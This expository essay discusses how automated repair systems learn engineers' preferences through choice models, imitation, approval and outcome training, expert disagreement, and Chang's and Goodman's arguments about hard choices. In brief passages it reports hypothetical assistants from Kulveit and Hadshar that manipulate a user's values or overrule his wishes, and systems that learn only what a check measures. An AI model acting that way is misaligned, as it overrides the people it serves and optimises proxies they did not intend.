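Economists know the problem from an example by Gerard Debreu, which *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) retells. A commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train. If the bus company adds a blue bus, she should still take the train about half the time, but the basic model gives each of the three options a one-third probability.

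In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on people. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there were two equally short paths, one on the left and one on the right, 47.5% of participants went left. A second group had two more paths on the right, of the same length. The basic model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The gap was statistically significant, though the group had just 37 people.

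A duplicate doesn't change which repair scores highest, so a system that carries out that repair still deletes logs. But duplicates in the lists a program learns from can make it rank the repairs wrongly. Suppose the records list three near-identical ways of deleting logs, and the engineer still deletes logs 69% of the time, using each way equally often. Each way then has a 23% share, compared with 31% for enlarging the disk. The fitted model therefore ranks enlarging the disk first, and a system that follows it matches her choice 31% of the time instead of 69%.

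Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced this reversal with chatbot answers in *RLHF and IIA*. They considered a case where a large majority of people prefer GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's short ones. A model trained on pairs of answers, one from each chatbot, correctly scored GPT-4's higher. A model trained instead on lists of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, scored GPT-3.5's higher.

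*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicates can also distort a standard model trained on pairs. The model ranks options by how often each one wins on average against all the others in the data. If enlarging the disk nearly always beats a rebuild, adding five more versions of the rebuild to the data raises the average for enlarging the disk. The paper proposes giving an option less weight in training when it closely resembles others. In a test with language models as the judges, duplicates changed the weighted model's scores much less than the standard model's.

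Bobu and colleagues apply a similar correction when predicting a choice. They divide each option's exp(u) by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Two identical ways of deleting logs would then each count as half, and the chance of B would return to 31%. For the grid, this method predicted that 47.5% would go left, which is closer to the observed 41%.

A "nested" model first predicts which group of options the person will choose from and then which member of the group. For the full disk, it would predict whether the engineer deletes logs or enlarges the disk, and then how she deletes them. Someone has to define the groups, and *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) notes that the results depend on the grouping. A team that grouped deleting logs with the rebuild, because both destroy data, would get different predictions. *ResLogit* (2019) avoids fixed groups by adding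 to each option's score a correction that depends on the other options. In its illustration with a car and two identical buses, the car keeps a share of about 47% instead of falling to a third.

When the list of repairs is short, a team can merge those that leave the system in the same state. This is harder with thousands of code patches, because two that differ by one character may do opposite things.

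### Choice, approval and outcome

Depending on its training records, the same model can learn to predict which repair a person would choose, how much she would approve of each repair, or how each repair would turn out. Suppose duplicate customer records take up most of the full disk, and the engineer doesn't know this during the night. The figures below are invented.

| Repair | Chance that she picks it | Her rating the next morning (0 to 10) | Chance that the disk still has room a month later |
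|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old logs | 69% | 6 | 50% |
| B: enlarge the disk | 31% | 8 | 85% |
| C: rebuild from last night's backup | Almost 0% | 1 | 95% |

When a disk is full, a system trained to imitate the person who maintains it deletes the logs, one trained on her ratings enlarges the disk, and one trained on the state of the disk rebuilds the database. All three would choose the same repair if the fastest one also lasted longest and left her nothing to regret. They choose differently when she acts out of habit, when consequences appear late, or when the measured outcome omits something she cares about, such as the three hours the database is offline during the rebuild.

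Imitation has long been a goal of automated repair. A team at ETH Zurich built AutoFix, a tool that suggests bug fixes. According to *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), the ultimate measure of the tool's quality was whether its first suggestion matched the fix the programmer had made (the match rate). Companies already have plenty of data for imitation.

Christiano proposes "approval-directed" agents, which estimate how highly their overseer would rate each action after thinking it over, then take the action with the highest expected rating. On Arbital, he compares this with an agent that maximises a formula for good results, and expects mistakes in specifying approval to do less damage than mistakes in specifying goals. For example, a careless overseer would produce a careless agent, but not one that worked hard towards the wrong end. However, the agent won't choose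 a repair whose merits the overseer can't recognise.

Approval also has to be a graded rating. Suppose the engineer gives 10 to the best repair and 0 to all the others, and there is a 1% chance that the logs are irreplaceable. Deleting them then has a 99% chance of being the best repair, so its expected rating is 9.9. Deleting irreplaceable logs would get a 0, the same rating as a slightly slow repair. Christiano therefore wants ratings to reflect how much worse one action is than another.

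Outcomes are the easiest to collect automatically, since a program can check whether a server stays up. But a system trained on outcomes learns only what the check measures, so it can miss what a correctness test leaves out.

### Systems that learned from human repairs

Prophet, one of the two patch-finding programs that Long and Rinard compared in 2016, used the exponential formula to order its search. In Long and Rinard's *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, u is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as whether a patch adds a condition around an existing command. Prophet learned the weights from patches people had made to other open-source projects. It multiplies the formula's result by a factor that favours changing lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones.

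One of the bugs was in the PHP interpreter, which sometimes displayed an error when a program only checked whether a piece of text had a character at a given position. The developers' fix suppressed the message in that case. Another patch exited the function early, which also skipped a later step that set the result, but it still passed all 6,957 tests. Prophet ranked this patch below the correct one because its learned weights penalise an early exit placed just before code that sets a value.

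Across 69 defects, the first passing patch was correct for 15 with Prophet's learned weights and for 11 with an order Long and Rinard had designed by hand. When they removed the features that describe how a patch uses the program's variables, the number for the learned weights fell from 15 to 10. They wanted to find a patch that worked, so they used human patches to learn what makes a patch valid rather than which valid patch a person would prefer.

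*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes how Facebook's Getafix learned from pairs of files showing code before and after a fix. Getafix found the edits in each pair, grouped similar edits into patterns and looked for places in new code where a pattern fit. It then ranked the resulting fixes by how likely they were to be correct. During code review, developers saw its suggestions next to certain automatic warnings.

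Other systems ask people questions instead of relying on old records. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) presents Learn2Fix, which shows the user who reported a bug what the program does with a new input and asks whether that behaviour is the bug. Fewer than 20 questions were enough to train a reasonably accurate predictor of the user's answers. The answers show which behaviour is wrong, so they help define a valid repair but don't rank the valid ones.

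Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2011), in *Guided Data Repair*, choose questions according to how useful the answers would be. Their system deals with databases that break their own rules, such as a rule that postcode 46360 belongs to Michigan City. It suggests corrections and groups similar ones together. To decide which group to show the user first, it estimates

benefit = rule's weight × sum of (chance that the user confirms the correction × violations it would remove ÷ records that would then satisfy the rule).

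In the paper's example, three corrections would change the city to Michigan City, and the chances that the user confirms them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 2.1. Each correction would remove one violation and leave one record that satisfies the rule, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1. The rule's weight is 0.5, so the benefit is 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05.

Within a group, the system first asks the user about the corrections it is least sure of. The user can confirm a correction, reject it or keep the original value, so the records include rejected options. The system estimates its uncertainty by training several slightly different predictors and measuring how much they disagree about the user's answer. If three out of five predict that the user will confirm a correction, one predicts a rejection and one predicts that the user will keep the original value, the uncertainty is 0.86 on a scale from 0 to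 1. If four agree, it is about 0.45.

On two real datasets of about 20,000 records each, roughly 1,000 answers were enough to achieve 90% and 94% of the possible improvement in data quality. But Yakout and colleagues simulated the user with a program that always gave the correct answer. A real user would make mistakes and might answer the same question differently on another day.

More recent models try to predict developers' preferences directly. For example, Spangher and colleagues trained a language model on merged and unmerged code changes. Such a model could rank patches that all pass the tests, although a merge is evidence that a change was acceptable, not that developers preferred it to other valid fixes.

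### HardwareDx

Google diagnoses faulty machines in its data centres with a learned system called HardwareDx (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). The machines have more than 100 replaceable parts, many of which a technician can either reseat (take out and plug back in) or replace. After each repair, tests lasting many hours show whether the machine is healthy. HardwareDx is trained to make three estimates from the test results, error messages, earlier repairs and a map of how the parts connect.

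| Estimate | What it measures | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Whether an expert would judge that a part needs attention | Experts' reviews of past cases |
| Propensity | How likely technicians are to take an action on a part | All recorded repairs, successful or not |
| Success | How likely the machine is to pass its next test after that action | The same repairs and the test results that followed |

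Estimating propensity means imitating human decisions, whereas success is an outcome. The fault estimate is closer to a considered judgement, because the experts see the whole history of a case and consult repair guidelines before deciding which parts someone should have worked on.

Wen and colleagues train the estimates together, but the deployed system uses only the fault estimate. If a part's fault estimate is above 50%, the system applies the next action in a fixed plan for that type of part. For a processor, the plan is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. HardwareDx has therefore learned which part to repair, but it still chooses the repair action by a written rule.

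A second method, which Google has tested only in simulation, considers both how likely technicians are to choose an action and how likely that action is to succeed. If the machine is likely enough to pass without any work on a part, the system leaves that part alone. Otherwise, it rules out the actions that technicians rarely take in such cases and picks the remaining action with the highest estimated chance of success.

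Wen and colleagues tested this method on 941 past repairs, looking at the last actions technicians took before the machine passed its tests. In 63.4% of the repairs, the method suggested all of these actions at some point, compared with 56.2% for Google's existing rules. The comparison can't show what would have happened if a technician had followed a different suggestion.

The evidence for the deployed method is stronger. Google randomly assigned machines to HardwareDx or to the old system, in which hundreds of hand-written rules add "badness" points to each part.

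| | H100 graphics processors | Google's own AI chips (TPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs analysed | 225 | 2,567 |
| Reduction in average repair time | 18.3% (standard error 7.6 points) | 16.1% (standard error 2.6 points) |
| Cases with an automatic diagnosis, old system | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Cases with an automatic diagnosis, HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

HardwareDx does better partly because it uses the layout of the machine. If two graphics processors that share a connection go missing, it usually recommends repairing the connection. If they are on separate connections, it recommends work on the processors. The hand-written rules had difficulty with such patterns.

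The trial shows that a learned diagnosis can beat a carefully maintained scoring rule, but it measured repair times rather than whether technicians agreed with the recommendations. People don't always prefer the faster repair, though they probably do more often in a data centre full of idle machines than in software.

The success estimate also has a weakness that Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If a machine needs two repairs and a technician makes them one after the other, the training data counts the first as a failure because the machine still fails its next test. If the technician swaps two parts at once and only one was faulty, both swaps count as successes.

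### Options missing from the records

Repair records seldom include the alternatives, so a program has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

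The same mistake could make a system delete data too readily. Suppose the engineer deleted the logs because she had no permission to enlarge the disk. Her only options were A and C, which both destroy data, so her choice is no evidence about w. A program that assumes B was available will infer that w is probably below 18, even if she would have paid thousands of dollars to keep the logs.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with a robot that learns from demonstrated routes across a grid. Wrong assumptions about the person's options often had no effect on the route the robot chose. The robot tended to be underconfident about the person's goals when it assumed she had more options than she did, and overconfident when it assumed she had fewer. The results were worst when the robot's list of her options included a best option she didn't have and left out some she did. In extreme cases,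 the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

A team can avoid much of this by recording the options when the engineer chooses, including which ones she had permission to use. For old cases, a language model could propose alternatives and the engineer could confirm which ones she had considered. This could work, since most of the Microsoft engineers could name alternatives after a warm-up, but their memories might not be reliable.

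### Deadlines, ignorance and goals

Even a complete list of options doesn't show why someone chose one of them. An engineer may make a quick fix because a release is due tomorrow, or delete logs because she doesn't know that an auditor needs them. A program given only the fix will treat both choices as preferences.

Deadlines are easier to handle because a team can record them. If the data includes the number of days until release, the program can learn that the engineer makes smaller changes as the release approaches. Ignorance is harder to record because she can't report a fact she didn't know. One solution is to give experts all the facts and have them review old cases, as Google does for HardwareDx, but collecting these reviews takes many months for each type of machine. A team that only wants to predict what the engineer would do tonight doesn't need to separate ignorance from preference.

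A more basic obstacle for a team that does want to separate them is that two explanations can fit the same choices. If the engineer deletes logs for seven disks out of ten, she may put a moderate value on data (w = 9.5) and be fairly consistent (a divisor of 10), or put little value on it (w = 1) and be more erratic (a divisor of 20). Under both explanations, she would choose A about 70% of the time. More examples would help here. If a bigger disk cost only 40 dollars, the first explanation would predict A 51% of the time and the second 61%.

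Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some ambiguities remain however much data there is. They write a person's behaviour as

π = p(R),

where R is her goals, expressed as a reward for each action, and p is the "planner", which includes all the reasoning and mistakes that lead from goals to actions. An observer sees only π. Suppose an engineer always restores service as fast as possible. At least three explanations fit:

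- She wants service back quickly and is good at achieving it.
- She has no goals and acts entirely from habit.
- She wants the outage to last as long as possible and always picks the action that serves this goal worst.

All three predict the same action in every situation, so watching her for longer can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any set of goals, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

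Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the habit explanation is among the simplest, because it only describes what she does. The program for the perverse explanation is barely longer than the one for the sensible explanation, because it just reverses both the goals and the planner. This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

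The result is less of a problem for imitation. A system that only has to predict the engineer's choice can use any of the three explanations, because they all give the same prediction. The ambiguity matters when the system is supposed to improve on her choices, because it then has to identify which of them were mistakes.

Designers can resolve this ambiguity only by adding assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, anyone who watched an engineer rush to restart a server would assume she wanted it running.

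### What pretrained models contribute

Large language models may supply some of these shared assumptions. Their training text includes many discussions in which engineers explain a fix, criticise someone else's or regret their own. In Findeis and colleagues' test, for instance, GPT-4o agreed with most of people's original choices before it received any principles.

A company could start with such a model's estimate of u and adjust it using its own records. It would then need fewer examples than if it started from nothing. Similarly, though on a small scale, patches from other projects had already helped Prophet rank patches for PHP.

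But Xu and colleagues describe a pretrained language model as "an agglomeration of behaviors", only some of which are worth copying. Such a model also can't contain unpublished facts, such as which logs a particular company's auditors want. Clark and colleagues found that different agents favour different kinds of repair, so a model's default choice may reflect how its developers trained it more than what most engineers would do.

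### New situations

A program trained on last year's repairs may face faults that nobody had seen then. HardwareDx shows both the problem and a partial solution. Wen and colleagues compared two versions of it on the H200, a newer graphics processor, at the chip's general release and four months later.

| | Accuracy at release | Accuracy four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 59.6% | Not available |
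| HardwareDx without training on earlier machines | 52.1% | 74.9% |
| HardwareDx with training on earlier machines | 72.2% | 94.2% |

The learned system did better than the rules on the new hardware from the start if it had earlier training, and worse if it didn't. Part of the benefit of earlier training came from a language model that converts error messages into numbers according to their meaning. When an update renamed the error "gpu-pcie-bus-error" to "nvfdpilot-gpu-pcie-bus-error", the two names still received similar numbers, so what the system had learned about the old name carried over.

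This works because connections and processors fail in similar ways on different machines. Preferences, however, may change abruptly. If a company signs a contract that fines it for every minute offline, its engineers may start choosing faster repairs, and the old records will predict their choices badly. The team can add the fine to the features if it knows the amount. Otherwise it has to collect new choices, and it can limit how many it needs by asking first about the cases whose answers would change its predictions most.

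### Overrated repairs

A learned score contains errors, and searching for the highest score tends to find overrated repairs. Suppose 100 unfamiliar repairs are equally good, but the system's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The highest-scoring one will, on average, seem about 25 minutes better than it is. A familiar repair that is 20 minutes better than the unfamiliar ones, and whose score is accurate, will lose to an overrated repair about 90% of the time. With only ten unfamiliar repairs, it would lose about 21% of the time.

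The problem is therefore worse for a program that generates thousands of patches than for an operator with three ways to free a disk. It is also worse for rare actions, because there are few examples to estimate their success from. Wen and colleagues warn that HardwareDx's success estimates for such actions can be unreasonably high, and that following them could create needless work, damage hardware and make technicians lose trust in the system.

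One solution is a propensity filter, which removes any action that technicians seldom take in similar cases. The system then chooses the remaining action with the highest predicted success. The filter doesn't distinguish between actions that are rare because they are dangerous and actions that are rare because nobody has thought of them, so it also removes some repairs that would have been better than the usual ones. A team that wants to match its engineers' choices will set the filter's threshold higher than a team that wants to improve on them.

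## Disagreement, ties and hard choices

A system can match its engineers' choice only if there is one to match. Two engineers may want different repairs for the same fault, or one engineer may have no preference between two repairs. In either case, h(s), the repair the responsible person would choose, isn't a single repair.

### How often experts agree

*Cyber Security Decision Support for Remediation in Automated Computer Network Defence* (Dondo, 2018) measured how often security experts agree with each other and with themselves. Software traced the routes an attacker could take through a small test network and listed sets of changes that would obstruct those routes. A change might be patching a vulnerable program, altering a firewall rule or changing a network service. Three of Dondo's colleagues, each with at least ten years' experience, went through 50 such lists and chose the best and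 second-best set on each.

The experts all saw the same facts about each option, including its cost, how much of the attacker's route map it would eliminate and how badly it would disrupt the organisation's work. They completed the survey three times. The table gives the range of agreement between sets of answers.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 72–84% | 46–58% | 66–72% |
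| Expert B | | 72–78% | 56–62% |
| Expert C | | | 88–92% |

On average, the experts repeated their own choice 80% of the time and matched a colleague's choice 60% of the time. All the experts' selections agreed in only 44% of cases.

Each expert was inconsistent, so they would have disagreed somewhat even with the same preferences. But this inconsistency probably explains only about half of the disagreement between colleagues. The rest seems to reflect lasting differences between people, which a system could learn if it knew who was on duty.

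METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that projects had already merged. They may have disagreed with one another, or individual maintainers may have judged the same patch differently at different times. Asking each maintainer to review the same patches again, as Dondo did with the experts, would help to separate these two possibilities.

Dondo regards the experts' inconsistency as a weakness and recommends using a formula, TOPSIS, instead. Najafi and Mirzaei tested the same method on a simulated digital twin, but Dondo gives equal weight to nine factors. The formula matched expert C 84–94% of the time, about as often as C's repeated choices matched each other, but it matched expert B only 54–60% of the time. It was certainly more consistent, but that doesn't show that its choices were better, because a program that always takes the first option on the list is also consistent.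 There were no correct answers to compare the choices with, so nobody knows whether the formula chose better than B.

The disagreements may also have been less serious than they look from the percentages, because the options often overlapped. One expert might have chosen two changes and another the same two plus a third. Dondo acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how much a mismatch matters. The options also differed in how much security they provided, so some disagreements may have been about what worked rather than about preference.

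### A 40/35/25 split

Suppose that, of 100 experienced engineers faced with the full disk, 40 would delete old logs, 35 would enlarge the disk and 25 would rebuild the database from a backup. A system that always deletes the logs will match a randomly chosen engineer 40% of the time. No system given only the facts about the disk can do better, because its match rate is an average of 40%, 35% and 25%, weighted by how often it chooses each repair.

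The chance that two randomly chosen engineers agree is

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, or 34.5%.

A system with a match rate of 40% agrees with the engineers more often than they agree with each other, even though 40% sounds poor. A match rate is hard to interpret unless someone has also measured how often people agree on the same cases.

A high match rate doesn't show that the choices are good, since a system that copies a bad habit shared by 95% of the engineers will score 95%.

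The most popular repair can also be the one that most people like least. Suppose the engineers rank the repairs as follows.

| Engineers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Delete logs | Enlarge disk | Rebuild |
| 35 | Enlarge disk | Rebuild | Delete logs |
| 25 | Rebuild | Enlarge disk | Delete logs |

Sixty of the 100 engineers think deleting the logs is the worst option. If they vote on two repairs at a time, enlarging the disk beats deleting the logs by 60 to 40 and beats the rebuild by 75 to 25. A system trained on what the engineers do would delete the logs, while one trained on their answers to "which of these two is better?" would enlarge the disk. The engineers' opinions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the team collected its data.

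Sometimes no repair beats all the others. If the last 25 engineers moved deleting logs up to second place, it would beat enlarging the disk by 65 to 35. Enlarging the disk would still beat the rebuild, and the rebuild would beat deleting logs by 60 to 40. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

AI developers have the same problem when the people who rate a model's answers disagree. If the developers pool the ratings and fit one score to each answer, 100 people with firm but different views can produce the same scores as one person who keeps changing her mind. Recording who made each choice avoids this. If all 100 engineers always stuck to their first choice, a system given the name of the engineer on duty could raise its match rate from 40% to 100%. But many repairs affect the whole team, so somebody still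 has to decide whose preference should count.

### Conflict within one person

A single engineer can also have conflicting goals. At three in the morning, she may want to restore service, keep the company's records and go back to bed. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, with some process that turns the parts' goals into an action. They argue that most proposals for making AI do what people want don't specify whether the AI should follow the outcome of that process or serve the parts.

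A system that follows the outcome of a person's inner conflict neglects the parts of the person that lost. A capable system might even change the person to make its task easier. In one of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, a user asks an assistant to make her more productive, and it reasons that she would work more if she stopped caring about her friends, sport and art.

An assistant that serves the parts of a person can end up overruling the person. Another user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with his partner. The assistant concludes that he would want to break up if he thought about it long enough, so it books somewhere horrible to speed up the breakup.

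A system that repairs databases has far less room to interfere, because it can only choose among valid fixes, but it still has to deal with the engineer's conflicting wishes. If it follows the wish she would act on, it deletes the logs. If it decides that her tiredness has too much influence at that hour, it might enlarge the disk instead. This resembles the earlier difference between what she would choose now and what she would choose on reflection.

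The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, quoted in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), compare a person's inner conflict to a jury whose members rank the options differently. In the engineer's case, one juror might care most about speed and another about records. But nobody can count her jurors, so she can't settle the matter by a vote of 60 to 40.

### Picking when nothing favours either option

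Sometimes the engineer is indifferent between repairs rather than torn between them. Suppose a database fails and she can switch to either of two identical standby machines. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977), in *Picking and Choosing*, call selecting one of them "picking". People choose when they have a reason to take one option over another, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent, as with a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket. In a later text, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which a guest may take only one. The guest has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take a particular one.

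If there are two equally good standby machines, a system that picks one at random will match the engineer's choice half the time, and none of its misses will matter. Anyone measuring match rate should therefore count either machine as a match.

People also pick when the outcome is important. If an engineer knows that one of her two backups is corrupt but can't test either before using it, she might as well take one at random. According to Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, people can also reasonably pick to save effort. For someone booking a hotel, taking a room that looks fine may be more sensible than comparing every room in the city.

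### A rollback or a patch

Other cases look like ties but may not be. Suppose a new release causes errors for some customers. The engineer can roll it back in 10 minutes, which also removes a feature customers have started to use. Or she can write and release a patch in 40 minutes, which keeps the feature but lets the errors continue for longer. She has thought about it and considers neither repair better.

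The economist Amartya Sen, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. Both of the engineer's repairs are maximal. They are also optimal if they are equally good, but otherwise there may be no optimal repair. Leaving the errors in place isn't maximal, because she thinks both repairs are better. So a system doesn't need to find a best repair before it fixes the service.

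To find out whether the two repairs are tied, the engineer can imagine that the rollback takes 9 minutes instead of 10. If she now prefers the rollback to the patch, it was a tie. If she still has no preference, it wasn't:

1. She considers the 10-minute rollback neither better nor worse than the patch.
2. She considers a 9-minute rollback better than a 10-minute one.
3. If the 10-minute rollback and the patch were equally good, the 9-minute rollback would therefore be better than the patch.
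4. She doesn't consider the 9-minute rollback better than the patch.
5. So the 10-minute rollback and the patch aren't equally good, although neither is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she applies it to desserts. Someone may find that neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastes better than the other, and still find neither better after adding whipped cream to the pie, even though the cream improves it. Chang cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do make such judgements.

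The improvement has to be large enough to matter to the engineer. If she doesn't care about one minute, step 2 is false and the test shows nothing, so she should try 8 minutes or 7. But a very large improvement, such as a rollback that takes two seconds, will usually decide the choice whether or not the repairs were tied.

If the 9-minute rollback is added to the list, the original rollback is eliminated because the faster one is better. The faster rollback and the patch are then both maximal, but neither is optimal. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, illustrate the same pattern with three options: saving a life and winning either of two cash prizes. Someone may prefer the bigger prize to the smaller one but be unable to rank either against saving the life.

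A system that gives each repair a single score can't represent the engineer's view. If the 10-minute rollback and the patch have the same score, adding anything for the saved minute ranks the 9-minute rollback above the patch. If their scores differ, the system already ranks one of them above the other.

The system also can't work out the engineer's view from records of what she did. Wang points out that someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, had no preference and picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking longer. The record is the same in all three cases. A questionnaire could offer "neither is better, and they aren't equal" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. Asking about a small improvement may be easier, since the engineer can answer without philosophical vocabulary.

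### Four explanations of hard choices

Philosophers disagree about why a small improvement to one option can fail to settle a choice. The four main explanations suggest different ways to handle such choices.

| Explanation | What it means for the rollback and the patch | What could settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the engineer can't tell which | More information or more thought |
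| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to give an answer here | A more precise standard |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | An arbitrary selection |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | A commitment to one of them |

Ignorance is the simplest explanation, and it probably accounts for many apparent hard choices in repair. The engineer doesn't know whether the patch contains a new bug or how many customers rely on the feature. Chang replies that people can face hard choices about things on which they are the authority, such as which dessert tastes better to them now. This reply works for desserts but not for the patch, because the engineer isn't an authority on whether it has bugs. Chang also argues that people can be sure enough that neither option is better without knowing everything, just as someone can be sure enough that the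 kitchen lights are off without going home to check. She accepts that being sure enough gets harder as the stakes rise.

Even if the engineer knew exactly how many customers would see errors and how many would miss the feature, the choice might still be hard because she has no definite rate for trading one against the other. Wang makes the same point about a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student could have forecast both outcomes perfectly and still not known which mattered more.

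John Broome and others explain such cases by vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact length of outage at which a rollback stops being better than a patch. Chang objects that if vagueness were the problem, people could settle a hard choice by arbitrarily making the standard more precise, which she thinks would ignore what makes the choice hard. A defender of Broome's account can reply that this is a perfectly good way to settle the choice.

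Joseph Raz holds that some options are incomparable, which is a stronger claim than that they share no unit of measurement. An apple pie and a lifetime's achievement share no unit, but the achievement is plainly worth more. Chang's main objection is that people choose rationally in hard cases, and she doesn't see how they could if the options were incomparable. Raz thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it rational. Chang answers that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, in which case the pear was already better.

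Her own explanation is that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they differ significantly in value but the difference doesn't favour either. This tends to happen when they are good in very different ways and roughly as good as each other overall.

Parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next as equality does. The 9-minute rollback is on a par with the patch, and the patch is on a par with the 10-minute rollback, but the 9-minute rollback is better than the 10-minute one. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity an extra difficulty for robots. A program that treated "on a par" as "equal" would rate the two rollbacks as equally good despite the difference in speed.

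### Chang's case for asking a person

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that machines should be able to recognise hard choices. Together with her earlier work, the argument runs as follows:

1. People sometimes face options that are on a par.
2. A machine that makes choices for people should reflect their values, so it should recognise when options are on a par.
3. If options are on a par, the way they compare never justifies tossing a coin between them. It would if the problem were ignorance, vagueness or incomparability.
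4. A person can settle the choice by committing to something one option offers, which gives her a new reason to take it.
5. So when a machine meets a hard choice, it should stop and let a person decide.

For example, the engineer might commit to never taking a feature away from customers, which would give her a reason to write the patch. An engineer at another company might commit to ending errors as quickly as possible and therefore roll back. Chang would say that neither made a mistake and that each became a slightly different person by choosing.

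In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and that this becomes misalignment when machines act on the ranking at scale. Suppose a system's score slightly favours rollbacks. In 1,000 cases like the engineer's, it will roll back every time, whereas engineers might have written the patch in half of them. It would match the engineers' choices about 50% of the time, as a coin toss would, but customers would lose the new feature twice as often. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project in which Chang is trying to build her approach into the design of AI systems.

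### Goodman's limit on automated decisions

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses parity to argue that there are choices AI can't make and shouldn't:

1. In a hard choice, neither option is better and they aren't equal.
2. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number.
3. Given any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal.
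4. So no objective function can represent a hard choice.
5. Settling a hard choice takes a commitment, which only a moral agent can make.
6. So AI can't resolve hard choices, and people shouldn't delegate them to it.

Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs. One definition requires the program to recognise good candidates equally often in both groups, while another requires men and women to have equal chances of being recommended. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three appealing conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman thinks some of the competing definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a program can apply it.

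Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's actions don't reveal her goals unless the observer adds assumptions about how she makes mistakes. Goodman suggests that her goals are hard to infer for a different reason: she may have no settled preference until she chooses. In that case, no h(s) exists before the engineer decides between the rollback and the patch, so better data can't reveal it.

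Step 4 holds for a single score, but a system can use more than one. Wang proposes giving an AI system several scoring rules with slightly different weights, each a reasonable way to balance the system's goals. If the rules all favour the same option, the system takes it. If they all rate two options as equal, it treats them as a tie. If they disagree, it labels the choice as hard.

For the faulty release, suppose one rule counts losing the feature as equal to 20 more minutes of errors, and the other counts it as equal to 35. Under each rule, the system chooses the fix with the lower score.

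| Repair | Score if the feature is worth 20 minutes | Score if the feature is worth 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute rollback | 30 | 45 |
| 9-minute rollback | 29 | 44 |
| 40-minute patch | 40 | 40 |

The first rule favours the rollback and the second favours the patch. Saving a minute doesn't change that, so the system gives the same answers as the engineer did in the small-improvement test. If the rollback took less than five minutes, both rules would favour it and the choice would no longer be hard.

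Somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the second rule set the feature's value at 25 minutes, both rules would favour the 10-minute rollback. A team could base the range on its engineers' judgements, but requiring everyone to agree might make too many choices count as hard. If Dondo's three experts had all had to agree, 56% of the cases would have counted as hard. Wang offers the proposal as a concept and hasn't tested it.

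Language models also complicate step 4, because they don't compare repairs by calculating a score for each. Wang notes that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT and that advanced models can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang doesn't think this means a model finds the choice hard, since it may only be predicting what people would say. This may not matter for a repair system, because if the prediction is accurate, the system will still put the question to the engineer.

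Recognising a hard choice doesn't settle it. Wang agrees with Goodman that today's AI can't rethink what it cares about until it has a preference, as Sartre's student could. An AI system that could revise its own goals in this way might also revise them in ways nobody wanted. But a system can always return a repair without resolving the choice this way, and during an outage a repair may be all the engineer needs.

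### Low stakes, conventions and doubts about parity

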